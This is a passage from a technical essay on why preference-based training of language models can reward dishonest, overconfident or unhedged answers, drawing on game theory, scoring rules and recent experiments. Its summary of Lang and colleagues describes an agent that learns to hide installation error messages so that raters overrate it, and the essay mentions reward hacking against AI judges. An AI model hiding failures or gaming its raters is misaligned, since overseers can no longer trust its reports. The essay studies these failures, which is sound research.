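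A boss in this position should hide his opinion until the worker has reported. *Why Yes Men*, an Overcoming Bias post about the model, objects that real bosses usually make their views clear to subordinates, perhaps to show dominance or because their own superiors judge them by how far their staff agree with them. This objection is about why firms behave as they do, and it doesn't change the worker's incentive. People who include their own opinion when they question a chatbot are in the same position as a boss who announces his estimate before the worker reports.

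Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that with an optimal contract, Prendergast's firm could have gotten the worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. Under that contract, the boss also asks for the worker's private information, which lets him separate what the worker measured from what the worker guessed about the boss. A pairwise comparison gives the developer only the two answers and the choice between them.

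### Raters who share the policy's information

Raters can reward honesty even if they have no more information than the policy. If they have the same information and draw the same conclusion from it, they also give "yes" a probability of p and prefer the more probable answer, which is the honest one. When p is 0.7, the raters and the policy are both wrong 30% of the time, but on the same questions, so the policy gains nothing by answering differently.

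A rater who sees the same evidence as the policy can still prefer a different answer if the two started with different probabilities. Suppose a document is four times as likely to exist if "yes" is true than if "no" is true. A policy that started at even odds gives "yes" a probability of 80% after seeing the document, while a rater who started at 10% reaches only 31% and picks "no".

More often, the policy has seen information that the rater has not. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that reads web pages for a user, who rates the answer without seeing the pages. In the paper's model, raters see only part of what happened and form a belief about the rest. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability that they choose one case over another, based on each case's average value under that belief.

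Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF then learns the value that raters believe the events had. The log-odds of a rater's choice equal the difference between the values they believe the two options have. Standard fitting assumes that raters saw everything, so it attributes this difference to what actually happened. The proof requires that the same events always look the same to the rater, and it covers direct preference optimization as well as training with a separate reward model.

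Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent that installs software while the rater reads only a log. The agent can discard error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace. Suppose a failure with a visible error is worth −4, a hidden failure −6 (since the user doesn't find out) and a skipped installation 0. If a rater who sees an empty log assigns probability h to a hidden failure and 1 − h to a skipped installation, the rater values that log at −6h. When h is below two thirds, this is higher than −4, and the agent gets more reward by hiding its failures. In their experiments, the trained agent stopped hiding errors exactly where they predicted using their own version of this calculation.

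A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem. In another of their examples, a successful installation leaves no message by default, but the agent can turn on a long log that the user would rather not read. If the rater takes the lack of a message as a sign that the agent skipped the work, the agent produces the log. On a question of fact, the equivalent would be a correct answer that includes far more evidence of the model's checking than the reader wants.

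These two patterns turn out to be the only ways to fail. Lang and colleagues define them against a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that raters overestimate the policy by more, on average, than they overestimate the reference, and that its apparent value is higher.
- *Overjustification* means that raters underestimate the policy by less than they underestimate the reference, and that its true value is lower.

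Their theorem compares the policy with the highest apparent value to the policy with the highest true value. If neither policy is best by the other's standard, the apparently best policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For any policy, apparent value minus true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference is larger for the apparently best policy, because its apparent value is higher and its true value is lower. It must therefore have a higher average overestimate (deceptive inflation), a lower average underestimate (overjustification) or both. The theorem describes the form a failure takes, but not how often failures occur.

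Instructing raters to choose differently does not always help. Lang and colleagues construct a case with three options in which no pattern of rater choices gives the best option the highest reward. The best option usually looks identical to a worse one, but occasionally produces the result of a third, which raters can recognise. If raters prefer the shared appearance, the worse lookalike gets the highest reward because it produces that appearance every time, and if they prefer the third option, that option does.

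### Raters who know the policy

Raters could make up for what they cannot see by knowing how the policy behaves. Lang and colleagues prove that if raters know exactly what the policy does in every situation, understand its environment and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the gap between its apparent and true value vanishes. Individual estimates may still be wrong, but their average over everything the raters might see equals the policy's true average value. These raters could grade the policy without looking at the results, by working out how well it does.

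In the installation example, take an agent that never skips the step and always hides its failures. Raters who know this recognise an empty log as a failure and value it at −6. They value a visible error at −4, so hiding a failure now lowers the reward. A policy that faces such raters can raise its reward only by getting better results. On a question of fact, the better result is a correct answer, so the policy does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely, and the reward therefore favours truthful answers.

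Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and ordinary training shows one reason why. The raters' knowledge has to keep up with every change in the policy, but the reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains. Suppose that at the start, an empty log usually means the agent skipped the step, and only one empty log in 20 conceals a failure. Well-informed raters correctly value an empty log at −0.3. But −0.3 is better than −4, so training makes hiding more common until nearly every empty log conceals a failure. The reward model still scores an empty log at −0.3. Fresh comparisons would correct this only if the raters found out how the agent had changed, which they can't learn from the log.

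Instead of informing the raters, a developer could try to correct for what they don't know. Lang and colleagues study how much the developer can learn about the true values from the raters' choices, given exact knowledge of what raters believe after each observation. The choices determine the average values under those beliefs, up to a constant. The developer therefore can't detect any change to the true values that leaves all these averages the same, and the researchers call the set of such changes the ambiguity. When a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, the choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success, and a reward that greatly overvalues suppression fits the choices perfectly. The example with the long log has no ambiguity, because each event contributes to several cases and the averages together determine its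 value.

In the two-answer model, a developer who knows a and b can work out the truth from enough votes on a question, because the share of votes for "yes" will be close to a if "yes" is true and close to 1 − b if it is false. This works even when raters are usually wrong, since the developer can reverse their verdict. It fails when a + b equals 1, because the two shares are then equal.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulated settings. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four, and the corrected version found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those three successes to luck because ambiguity remained. They also prove that, without ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the recovered values. In practice, raters' beliefs are hard to know. They differ between people, and to correct for a misconception on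 a factual question, the developer has to know that raters hold it, which is close to knowing the answer already.

### Raters who learn the outcome later

For some questions, nobody knows the answer when the policy responds, but everybody will later. If raters wait for an election result before comparing two predictions of the winner, they know the answer, and truthful answers get the highest reward.

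A developer may be able to let raters learn the outcome for only some of the comparisons. Suppose the raters in the 30/70 example learn it before a share m of their choices and otherwise vote as before. The threshold for "yes" becomes 0.3 + 0.2/m. If m is below two sevenths, "no" earns more reward however sure the policy is of "yes". A policy that is 90% sure of "yes" earns more by answering "yes" only once m exceeds one third. When m is one half, the threshold is still 0.7. It reaches 0.5, the threshold for honest answers, only when raters always learn the outcome.

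Until they learn the outcome, even raters who care only about the truth have a reason to favour answers that fit what they already believe. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, illustrate this with a newspaper that reports that cold fusion has succeeded. Readers who think this very unlikely will reasonably conclude that the newspaper has poor sources. A newspaper that wants to seem reliable may therefore withhold the story even if it believes the story is true.

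In their model, an event either happens or doesn't, and readers consider one outcome more likely. An excellent news outlet always knows and reports the truth, while an ordinary outlet's information is only sometimes right. An ordinary outlet wants readers to think it is excellent. Suppose readers give the likelier outcome a 70% chance, and an ordinary outlet's information is right 80% of the time. Readers then expect an excellent outlet to report the likelier outcome 70% of the time and an honest ordinary outlet to report it only 62% of the time, so a report of the less likely outcome suggests that the outlet is ordinary.

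With no check on the facts, the ordinary outlet therefore suppresses some of its surprising findings until it too reports the likelier outcome 70% of the time. If θ is the readers' belief and π the accuracy of the outlet's information, the share it suppresses is

(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / (θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π),

which here comes to 21%. An outlet that starts from the same belief as its readers would give each of these findings a probability of 63%, so when it suppresses one, it reports something that it thinks is probably false.

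If readers sometimes learn the truth from independent evidence, an outlet they catch in an error can no longer pass for excellent. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that the slant therefore shrinks as readers become more likely to learn the truth, and disappears before they are certain to. With the numbers above, the cut-off is a 38% chance if half of all outlets are excellent and an outlet's payoff is proportional to its reputation. They also report that local sports columnists, whose forecasts readers can check within days, do not unduly favour the home team.

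Competition between news outlets can provide evidence of whether a report is true, because a rival may expose a false one. But Gentzkow and Shapiro show that adding outlets may change nothing if they all have the same owner. The two answers in a pairwise comparison usually come from the same language model, so they resemble outlets with a common owner more than competing outlets.

Judging experts after the event does not always make them honest if they want to appear well informed, as Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002) show in *Professional Advice*. In their model, an expert receives evidence of varying strength and makes a report, and an evaluator then sees the outcome and estimates the expert's ability. For almost all prior beliefs and payoffs, the expert would gain by misreporting if the evaluator assumed her report was truthful.

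In the version with two equally likely outcomes, a bold report that proves wrong lowers an expert's reputation more than a bold report that proves right raises it. If the evaluator takes her report at face value, her best report has exactly half the log-odds of her real belief, so an expert who is 70% sure does best to say she is about 60% sure. A sensible evaluator expects this understatement and stops taking her stated confidence literally. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's main model, experts can then convey at most the direction of their evidence, not its strength. This limit of two messages is specific to that model, and the researchers give an example with different assumptions in which experts can convey three.

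A bare answer conveys only a direction, so this result doesn't make it less informative when the two outcomes are equally likely beforehand. When one is more likely, even the direction can be lost. In an earlier version of the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999) show that if everyone initially gives one of two outcomes a probability above two thirds, no expert can credibly convey anything, however good her reputation. Suppose that probability is 70% and the expert is of middling ability. The strongest contrary evidence she could receive would leave her 56% sure of the less expected outcome, but she still could not convey this. If the evaluator never learns the outcome, the expert can convey no information, except possibly when the outcomes are equally likely beforehand.

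This case differs from the election example in what raters reward. Raters who learn the outcome can simply pick the correct answer, which rewards being right. If they instead use the outcome to judge which answer came from the better-informed source, they reward seeming well informed, and Ottaviani and Sørensen's results apply. A developer who asks only which answer is "better" leaves raters free to do either.

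Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the theory in a laboratory with 94 participants. A computer drew a ball with a coloured shell and a hidden coloured core from one of two urns. The shell and core always matched in the informative urn, while their colours were unrelated in the uninformative one. A reporter saw the shell and reported a colour. An evaluator saw the report and the core, and estimated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. The higher this estimate was, the more the reporter earned. Reporters who saw an orange shell could falsely report blue, but those who saw a blue shell had to report it truthfully.

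Blue cores made up 60% of the balls in some rounds and 80% in others. In theory, honest reporting can be a stable outcome below 75%, so at 60% but not at 80%. Reporters chose in advance what they would do after seeing each colour. Among experienced participants, 49% of these plans were honest at 60% and 37% at 80%. Honesty was more common at 60%, as predicted, but about half the plans there were still dishonest.

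The 60% rounds are the better guide to preference rewards. When 80% of cores are blue, a reporter who sees an orange shell should still think the core is more likely to be blue, by 57% to 43%, so a false report of "blue" hides information but names the more probable colour. When 60% are blue, an orange shell makes an orange core twice as likely as a blue one, so a reporter who plans to say "blue" is planning to name the less probable colour. Given how evaluators actually judged, reporters gave up very little by doing so, since honesty in the 60% rounds was worth only 2.4 points more than lying on a scale of 100. In the 80% rounds, lying was worth 10.4 points more than honesty.

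The evaluators also departed from theory. They should have given less weight to whether a "blue" report proved accurate in the 80% rounds, where reporters had more reason to lie, but they gave it more. An accurate "blue" report earned 19 points more than an inaccurate one in the 60% rounds and 26 points more in the 80% rounds. When Meloso and colleagues replaced the evaluators with a computer that treated every report as honest and applied Bayes' rule, reporters in the 60% rounds learned to tell the truth. They did not when the computer started with no assumption about their honesty and learned from experience. In Bocconi University's *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable*, Nunnari concludes that evaluators should judge more by how accurate a statement proves to be and less by the statement itself.

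## Answers that state a probability or admit not knowing

When a question has two possible answers and raters know which is correct, a policy that gives bare answers does best by choosing the one to which it assigns the higher probability. But a bare "yes" doesn't show whether the policy's confidence is 55% or 99%, and someone acting on the answer may need to know. The policy can express uncertainty by stating a probability, hedging or saying that it doesn't know. Pairwise comparisons can penalise honesty in such answers even when every rater knows the correct answer.

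### Picking the report closer to the outcome

Suppose a policy outputs a probability q that it will rain tomorrow. After seeing the weather, a rater compares q with the probability in a rival answer and picks whichever was closer to what happened, so the higher probability wins if it rained and the lower one wins if it stayed dry.

Let F(q) be the share of rival reports below q, and leave exact ties aside. A policy that believes rain has probability p wins with probability

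p · F(q) + (1 − p) · (1 − F(q)) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) · F(q).

F(q) never falls as q rises, so if p is above one half, a higher report wins at least as often as a lower one, and no report wins more often than a report of 1. If p is below one half, no report wins more often than a report of 0. When rival reports are spread evenly from 0 to 1, F(q) equals q, and a policy with a belief of 0.7 wins with probability 0.3 + 0.4q. It wins 58% of the time by reporting 0.7 and 70% of the time by reporting 1. Against such rivals, the win rate equals the score under an improper scoring rule, 1 minus the distance between report and outcome.

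Training usually compares a sample with other samples from the same policy, which doesn't remove the reward for overstating confidence. If the others all honestly report 0.7, a sample that reports 0.71 wins 70% of its comparisons, and if they all report 1, a sample that reports 0.7 wins only 30%.

The quadratic score prevents this exaggeration because a report of 1 scores only 0.09 better than a report of 0.7 if it rains, but 0.51 worse if it stays dry. A pairwise comparison ignores these margins and counts either result as one win. Switching from squared to unsquared error would not change the comparison, because both put the two reports in the same order once the outcome is known.

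In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had two 14-billion-parameter models make pairs of forecasts for questions from the prediction market Polymarket, then used direct preference optimization to train the models to favour the forecast closer to the outcome. On 2,300 later questions, the mean squared error fell from 0.221 to 0.200 for Phi-4 and from 0.212 to 0.197 for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

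The models evidently learned something from the rule about which outcome was more likely. But the results also fit forecasts becoming more extreme. For the DeepSeek model, the share of forecasts with a squared error below 0.05 rose from 23% to 33%, while the share with an error above 0.5 rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. Better information could explain the increase in small errors but not the increase in large ones. Most forecasts still fell between these two groups, so training stopped well short of the optimum, which is to report 0 or 1. Turtel and colleagues note that squared error discourages overconfidence, but their training used only the order of the two forecasts.

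In a follow-up, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the squared-error score as the reward. When training rescaled the rewards on each question to a common spread, 39% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% without rescaling.

### A contest that rewards honest forecasts

Forecasting contests have the same problem, as in Witkowski and colleagues' example of two rivals with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, describe real cases, including Metaculus tournaments that reward distorted probabilities by paying only the top few places. They add that forecasters may treat a flawed score as feedback on their performance. A forecaster can therefore learn to exaggerate without trying to exploit the rules, which is closer to how training affects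 a policy.

The theorem that no deterministic contest is strictly incentive compatible follows from a counting argument. With a single event and the rivals' reports fixed, any report wins in both outcomes, in neither, only if the event happens, or only if it doesn't. There are infinitely many possible beliefs but only these four patterns, so two different beliefs must produce the same pattern when reported. A forecaster who holds one of them has the same chance of winning by reporting the other.

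Witkowski and colleagues get around this with a lottery. Let R be a proper scoring rule with values between 0 and 1, such as the quadratic score. With two forecasters who report q and s, the one who reports q wins the prize with probability

1/2 + 1/2 · (R(q, X) − R(s, X)).

Her report does not affect her rival's score, so her chance of winning is half her own score plus a term she cannot influence. She maximises that chance by reporting her belief. Against the rival who reports 0.9, the forecaster with a belief of 0.8 expects to win 50.5% of the time if she reports 0.8 and 48.5% if she reports 1.

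Each of the n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of winning, and the lottery adds 1/n times the difference between her score and the average score of the others. The more accurate forecaster is more likely to win, but the result still depends heavily on luck. For one event and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no incentive-compatible contest can favour the more accurate forecaster more strongly than this lottery does without sometimes favouring the less accurate one.

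The lottery has to subtract scores. Witkowski and colleagues show that if each forecaster's chance of winning were instead her share of the total score, forecasters would have an incentive to shift their reports towards the less likely outcome, because the total can differ between outcomes. The Bradley-Terry formula also divides by a total, so it does not necessarily create the same incentives as the lottery.

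A contest can also cover many events and give the prize to the highest total score. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) finds that misreporting persists in larger contests of this kind, but that forecasters stay approximately truthful under some conditions. A rater comparing two answers to one question is judging a contest with a single event.

### When Bradley-Terry raters come close to the lottery

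Suppose raters know the outcome and pick report q over report s with probability

σ(k · (R(q, X) − R(s, X))),

where R is the quadratic score and k measures how sharply they respond to a difference in scores. Near zero, the logistic function is almost a straight line, σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4. If k times the difference is small, the chance of winning is therefore close to 1/2 + (k/4) · (R(q, X) − R(s, X)), which is the lottery with a different slope. If k is large, the closer report wins almost every time.

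The table shows what happens to a policy with a belief of 0.7 whose rival always reports 0.5.

| Sharpness k | How often raters pick a perfect report over the worst possible one | Win rate if the policy reports 0.7 | Win rate if it reports 1 | Report that wins most often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 51.0% | 49.0% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 99% | 55.2% | 55.1% | 0.82 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 67.5% | 69.5% | 1.00 |

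Honest forecasts win most often only when raters are indecisive. At k = 1, raters comparing a forecaster who was certain and right with one who was certain and wrong prefer the wrong one 27% of the time. The advantage of honesty over claimed certainty is then only two percentage points, so detecting it takes many comparisons.

These figures apply if the reward is the win rate. A fitted Bradley-Terry score can give better incentives if the reward model can learn the outcome of each question, which is possible for questions about the past whose answers it already encodes. On each such question, the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the fitted score of a report q is k · R(q, X) plus a constant. This is a proper scoring rule for every k, so even at k = 20, a policy that can't determine the outcome gets the highest expected score by reporting the probability it assigns, although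 it would win more comparisons by reporting certainty.

To recover these scores, the developer needs to observe how often raters pick the worse report. If they never do, the comparisons determine only the order of the reports. The final scores could then rise in equal steps as the report gets closer to the outcome, or equal the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and the comparisons would fit both equally well. Extreme reports score highest on average under the first rule, while honest reports do under the second.

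The reward model often lacks the information to determine the outcome, as with questions about the future. Suppose it rains on 70% of the days that the reward model can't distinguish. Each report then gets one score for all these days, and the fit orders the reports by their average win rate, as in the Borda-count theorem. With a small k, a report near 0.7 gets the highest score. A policy with better information may put the chance of rain on one of these days at 95%, but it still gets the most reward for reporting about 0.7. An honest report gets the most reward only if the policy's estimate happens to agree with the probability implied by the reward model's information.

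### Saying "I don't know"

Suppose raters prefer a right answer to "I don't know" 95% of the time and prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer 80% of the time. If the developer fits Bradley-Terry scores and the reward model can tell right answers from wrong ones, a right answer scores log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 above "I don't know" and a wrong one scores log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 below it. A policy whose best guess has probability p of being right gains by guessing if

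2.94 · p > 1.39 · (1 − p),

which is true above 32%. A policy that is 35% sure therefore earns more by guessing, although it will be wrong about two times in three. If the reward is the win rate against "I don't know", the guess wins with probability 0.95p + 0.2(1 − p), and the threshold is 40%.

In general, let c be the chance that raters prefer a right answer to "I don't know", and w the chance that they prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer. With Bradley-Terry scores, guessing pays when

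p > log(w / (1 − w)) / (log(c / (1 − c)) + log(w / (1 − w))).

| Right answer preferred to "I don't know" (c) | "I don't know" preferred to a wrong answer (w) | Threshold with Bradley-Terry scores | Threshold with win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 32% | 40% |
| 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 99% | 61% | 52% |
| 60% | 99% | 92% | 83% |
| 95% | 40% | guessing always pays | guessing always pays |

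In the last row, raters usually prefer a wrong answer to an admission of ignorance, as they might if they often miss the error. Guessing then earns more reward than admitting ignorance, however unsure the policy is.

The formula does not include the harm done by a wrong answer. If a wrong answer does λ times as much harm as a right answer does good, the policy should guess only when its confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% if the harm equals the good and 90% if the harm is nine times as large. A question about a film's release date might call for the 50% threshold, and one about a drug dose for the 90% threshold. If raters choose with the frequencies in the first row on both questions, the reward sets the threshold at 32% for both, as if a wrong answer did less than half as much harm as a right answer does good.

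Raters who care about the harm can choose "I don't know" more often on the medical question, but this raises the threshold only a little. With c at 95%, a 90% threshold would require raters to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer by odds of about 320 billion to one. If the reward is the win rate, the threshold could not exceed 53% even if they always preferred "I don't know" to a wrong answer. Raters could produce a 90% threshold more easily if they preferred right answers only weakly, for instance with c at 60% and w at 97.5%. But people who see a correct answer next to "I don't know" have no reason to pick the correct one only 60% of the time.

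A developer who rewards answers directly can choose the confidence threshold above which a model should answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rule that gives a reward of 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If a policy has confidence p in its answer, its expected reward for answering is p − τ, so answering is better than abstaining whenever p is above τ. The prompt also includes the value of τ, which matters because "I don't know" doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, and a policy can use it honestly only if it is given the confidence required to answer.

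A model may not learn when to abstain even if the reward gives it the right incentive. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on grade-school maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. At low penalties, the model still answered most of the problems on which abstaining had the higher expected reward, given its earlier success rate. At a penalty that required 90% accuracy for answering to be worthwhile, it got only 77% to 80% of its answers right, but it also abstained on some problems that it had always solved before training.

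### Fitting a model's own probabilities to comparisons

A language model also has a probability of producing each possible answer, which it never states. Direct preference optimization adjusts these probabilities to fit the judge's comparisons. The adjusted probabilities can differ from the true frequencies even if the judge is truthful.

Suppose a robot pushes a cube, which ends up on the left half the time, on the right half the time and never in the middle. A judge sees where it ended up and picks whichever of two descriptions is nearer. "Middle" beats "right" when the cube went left and beats "left" when it went right, so it wins half its comparisons with each. "Left" and "right" also beat each other half the time. The three descriptions therefore get equal Bradley-Terry scores, and a model whose probabilities fit those scores gives each position one third, including the middle, where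 the cube never ends up.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, found an effect of this size in a simulated robot arm. The arm pushes a 4 cm cube towards a goal, past an object that should not be touched. Each push has 12 possible outcomes, defined by where the cube finishes, whether that object is touched and whether the cube drops. Nine of the outcomes count as hazards. The outcome depends on friction, control delay and a small position error, none of which the model observes. The simulation runs all 80 combinations of these factors for each push, which gives the exact probability of every outcome.

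The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on exact probabilities of this kind. On layouts it had not seen, its estimates of the chance of a hazard were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points. They then continued training with comparisons. The judge looked at what actually happened and picked the nearer of two candidate outcomes, counting a mistake about contact twice as heavily as one about the cube's final position or a drop. For a winner w and a loser l, the loss was

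−log(p(w) / (p(w) + p(l))),

where p is the model's own probability for an outcome. This is the loss of direct preference optimization with β = 1 and a starting model that treats all outcomes as equally likely.

With 64 comparisons per push, the probability the model assigned to outcomes that none of the 80 combinations produces rose from 0.8% to 39% in one run and 43% in another. It was already 33% with 16 comparisons, and it did not fall with 1,024. For one push, the model put the chance of a hazard at 36.7% when the true value was 20%.

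More data did not help because the model was converging on the optimum of the loss. Shi and colleagues computed this optimum before training, from the true probabilities, the judge's rule and the way they drew candidates. It puts an average of 37.9% of the probability on outcomes that never occur. With 1,024 comparisons, the trained model was less than 9 percentage points from this optimum but at least 34 from the true probabilities. The computed optimum was also better at predicting which outcomes would gain probability than a forecast that spread the same amount evenly.

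The Borda-count theorem explains the order of the scores when developers draw pairs uniformly, but someone who uses probabilities also needs their values. A user who asked only for the most likely outcome would hardly notice the change, because the trained model's most likely outcome still matched the true one for about 94% of pushes, almost as often as before.

In the rain example, a policy that states a probability and is rewarded for being closer should claim certainty. The robot model erred in the opposite direction. It spread its probability too widely because its probabilities had to reproduce how often each outcome wins comparisons, and an outcome that never happens can still win many of them. With a smaller β, the same scores would produce a more concentrated distribution, but it would still reflect wins rather than how often each outcome happens.

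#### A likelihood that includes the judge's rule

The comparisons contain enough information to avoid the distortion. In the three-position example, "left" beats "middle" only if the cube went left, so the share of these comparisons that "left" wins gives p(left) = 0.5. "Middle" beats "right" if the cube went left or stopped in the middle, so the share that "middle" wins gives p(left) + p(middle) = 0.5. Subtracting the first from the second gives p(middle) = 0.

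Shi and colleagues built this reasoning into a second loss. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability the model gives to outcomes that would have led to the judge's verdict. Its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities are the true ones. A model trained with this loss on the same comparisons, from the same starting point, put only 0.5% to 0.6% of its probability on outcomes that never occur. However, the developer must know the judge's rule exactly, and Shi and colleagues did not test the loss with an estimated rule. They present the method as a way to find the cause of the problem, not as a practical remedy.

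#### The cost to decisions

The distorted probabilities had a limited effect on the robot's decisions. Shi and colleagues let the robot push if the predicted chance of a hazard was at most 23%. They had chosen this limit for the model before it received comparisons. After Bradley-Terry training, the robot wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. On a scale where a successful push earns 100 points and a hazard loses 300, it scored 3.2 points less per decision than with the model trained on the judge-aware loss. On pushes that neither model had trained on, the gap was 1.3 to 1.8 points.

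Choosing a new limit for the distorted model removed this loss, because the model still ranked pushes by risk fairly well. But choosing that limit requires data on true outcomes, which comparisons are meant to replace. When the penalty for a hazard was nine times the reward for a success, the distorted model did better than the judge-aware model at 64 comparisons, because its overestimates of risk worked as a safety margin. This advantage did not last at 1,024 comparisons.

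Much of the loss came from four physically impossible outcomes, all of which count as hazards, such as a cube that falls off the table and ends up on it. With these excluded, the model still moved about 29 percentage points onto outcomes that never occurred for that push, but the average loss was only 0.6 points, and the researchers could not rule out zero. The robot's choices among several pushes were still slightly worse.

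The distortion also persisted when they simulated 252 combinations of hidden factors for each push and when they drew the candidates in four other ways. But the experiment used one small model, one task and one judge with a fixed rule, and most settings had only two runs. The computed optimum does not depend on the language model, so other models trained on the same loss would have the same target, but it is unknown whether they would reach it.

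### Do raters reward confident wording?

Raters in these examples know the outcome and care only about accuracy. Real raters and reward models also react to how an answer sounds. A policy can express doubt by adding "I'm not entirely sure", and for training to produce an honest policy, the reward must favor adding this when the policy's confidence is low.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of hedging on five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They took right and wrong answers to questions from four benchmarks and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some of them. When the right answer was hedged, the reward models preferred it to an unhedged wrong answer less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9 points for the oldest model to 31 for the smallest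 of the newer ones.

It is reasonable for a reward model to prefer right answers without a hedge, since they are more useful to readers. But for hedging to earn more reward at low confidence, the reward model must prefer the hedged version when the answer is wrong, and it usually doesn't. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the leaderboard's top model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer only 2.4% of the time. It preferred the plain version of a right answer almost every time. Plain wording therefore wins more often on these questions, regardless of the policy's confidence.

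One of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark was an exception. On PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong options, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher than the unhedged version 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues used one standard hedge for this test, so a policy might find other ways to express doubt that reduce its reward less.

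In another test, reward models chose between labels of low, medium and high confidence. The correlation between the preferred label and whether the answer was right ranged from close to zero to 0.35, so some reward models favour stated confidence partly in line with accuracy. Earlier, in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) had attached random confidence scores to otherwise identical answers. They found that reward models consistently favoured high scores, even on answers that raters had originally rejected.

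There is more evidence that human raters dislike hedging than that they favor bold claims. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined preference datasets and found that phrases expressing certainty were slightly more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones. Raters chose plain text 9% more often than text with such phrases, and they also marked down expressions of doubt. This is weaker evidence than a comparison in which only the hedge changes, because the texts differed in other ways and the hedged answers may have been worse.

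*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports a similar pattern for language models used as raters. Every model tested, including GPT-4o, gave lower scores to answers with phrases about how sure the writer was, especially when those phrases expressed doubt. With raters like these, a policy earns more reward by leaving out expressions of doubt, even if it doesn't add words like "certainly".

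## When the rater is an AI judge

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model do the rating, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The incentive test is the same as for human raters. But an AI judge applies the same weights to every question, so its mistakes tend to recur in similar cases, and training gives the policy many chances to learn them.

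### Four forms of the reward

| Form of reward | What reaches the judge | What the policy can predict |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model fitted to AI comparisons | The question and two answers. During training, the reward model receives the question and one answer | Any regular tendency of the judge that the reward model has picked up |
| A judge that compares each answer with a baseline | The question, the policy's answer and the baseline answer | The judge's tendencies, and often the baseline, if the starting model wrote it |
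| A judge that gives a single score | The question and one answer | The judge's tendencies |
| A judge with a rubric or a reference answer | The question, one answer, and the grading criteria or the correct answer | What rubrics usually reward, or what the correct answer probably is |

Which answer gets the highest reward can depend on the baseline. Suppose an AI judge's choices vary from query to query with the same frequencies as in the Australian example, so it picks Canberra over either rival 60% of the time and Sydney over Melbourne every time. If the baseline is "Melbourne", Sydney gets 100% and Canberra gets 60%. If the baseline is "Sydney", Canberra still gets 60%, but Sydney gets 50% because it is compared with itself.

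A single score involves no comparison, but the same test applies. Let the judge accept a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. An answer that the policy thinks correct with probability p then has an expected reward of

f + (t − f) · p.

If t is greater than f and both are the same for every answer, the most probable answer gets the highest expected reward, however many possible answers there are. The difference t − f measures how much more reward the judge gives a correct answer than a wrong one. If the policy can find wrong answers that the judge accepts unusually often, f is no longer the same for every answer, and the condition fails.

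### A judge that holds the correct answer

*TruthRL* (2025) gives its judge the correct answer to the question and tells it to treat that answer as correct. The judge gives 1 for a match and, with few exceptions, 0 for anything else. If the judge follows these instructions, t is 1 and f is 0, so the expected reward is p and the policy does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely. A near miss now gets the same reward as any other error. This also solves the problem with the bridge, where raters who knew the date favoured the middle year because it was never far off.

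The judge still has to apply the reference answer correctly. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), which rewards answers to factual questions in this way, warns that less capable judges can mark wrong answers as correct and mislead training. Errors in the answer key also matter if the policy can predict them.

A rubric can bring the judge close to this position. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge reads a source passage and a list of criteria, while the policy reads only the question. The policy therefore has to predict what the passage supports. This is a good substitute for predicting the truth if the passage is accurate and the criteria cover what matters. The paper had not yet measured how well its judge agreed with people or with other judges.

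However, a developer who has the correct answers hardly needs the judge. The judge then mainly has to recognise different wordings of the same answer. AI judges matter more when nobody has an answer key. Experiments simulate this by hiding the key from the judge and using it only to measure accuracy.

### A weaker judge without the answer

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. It read the question and the trained model's visible solution, but not that model's private reasoning, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour.

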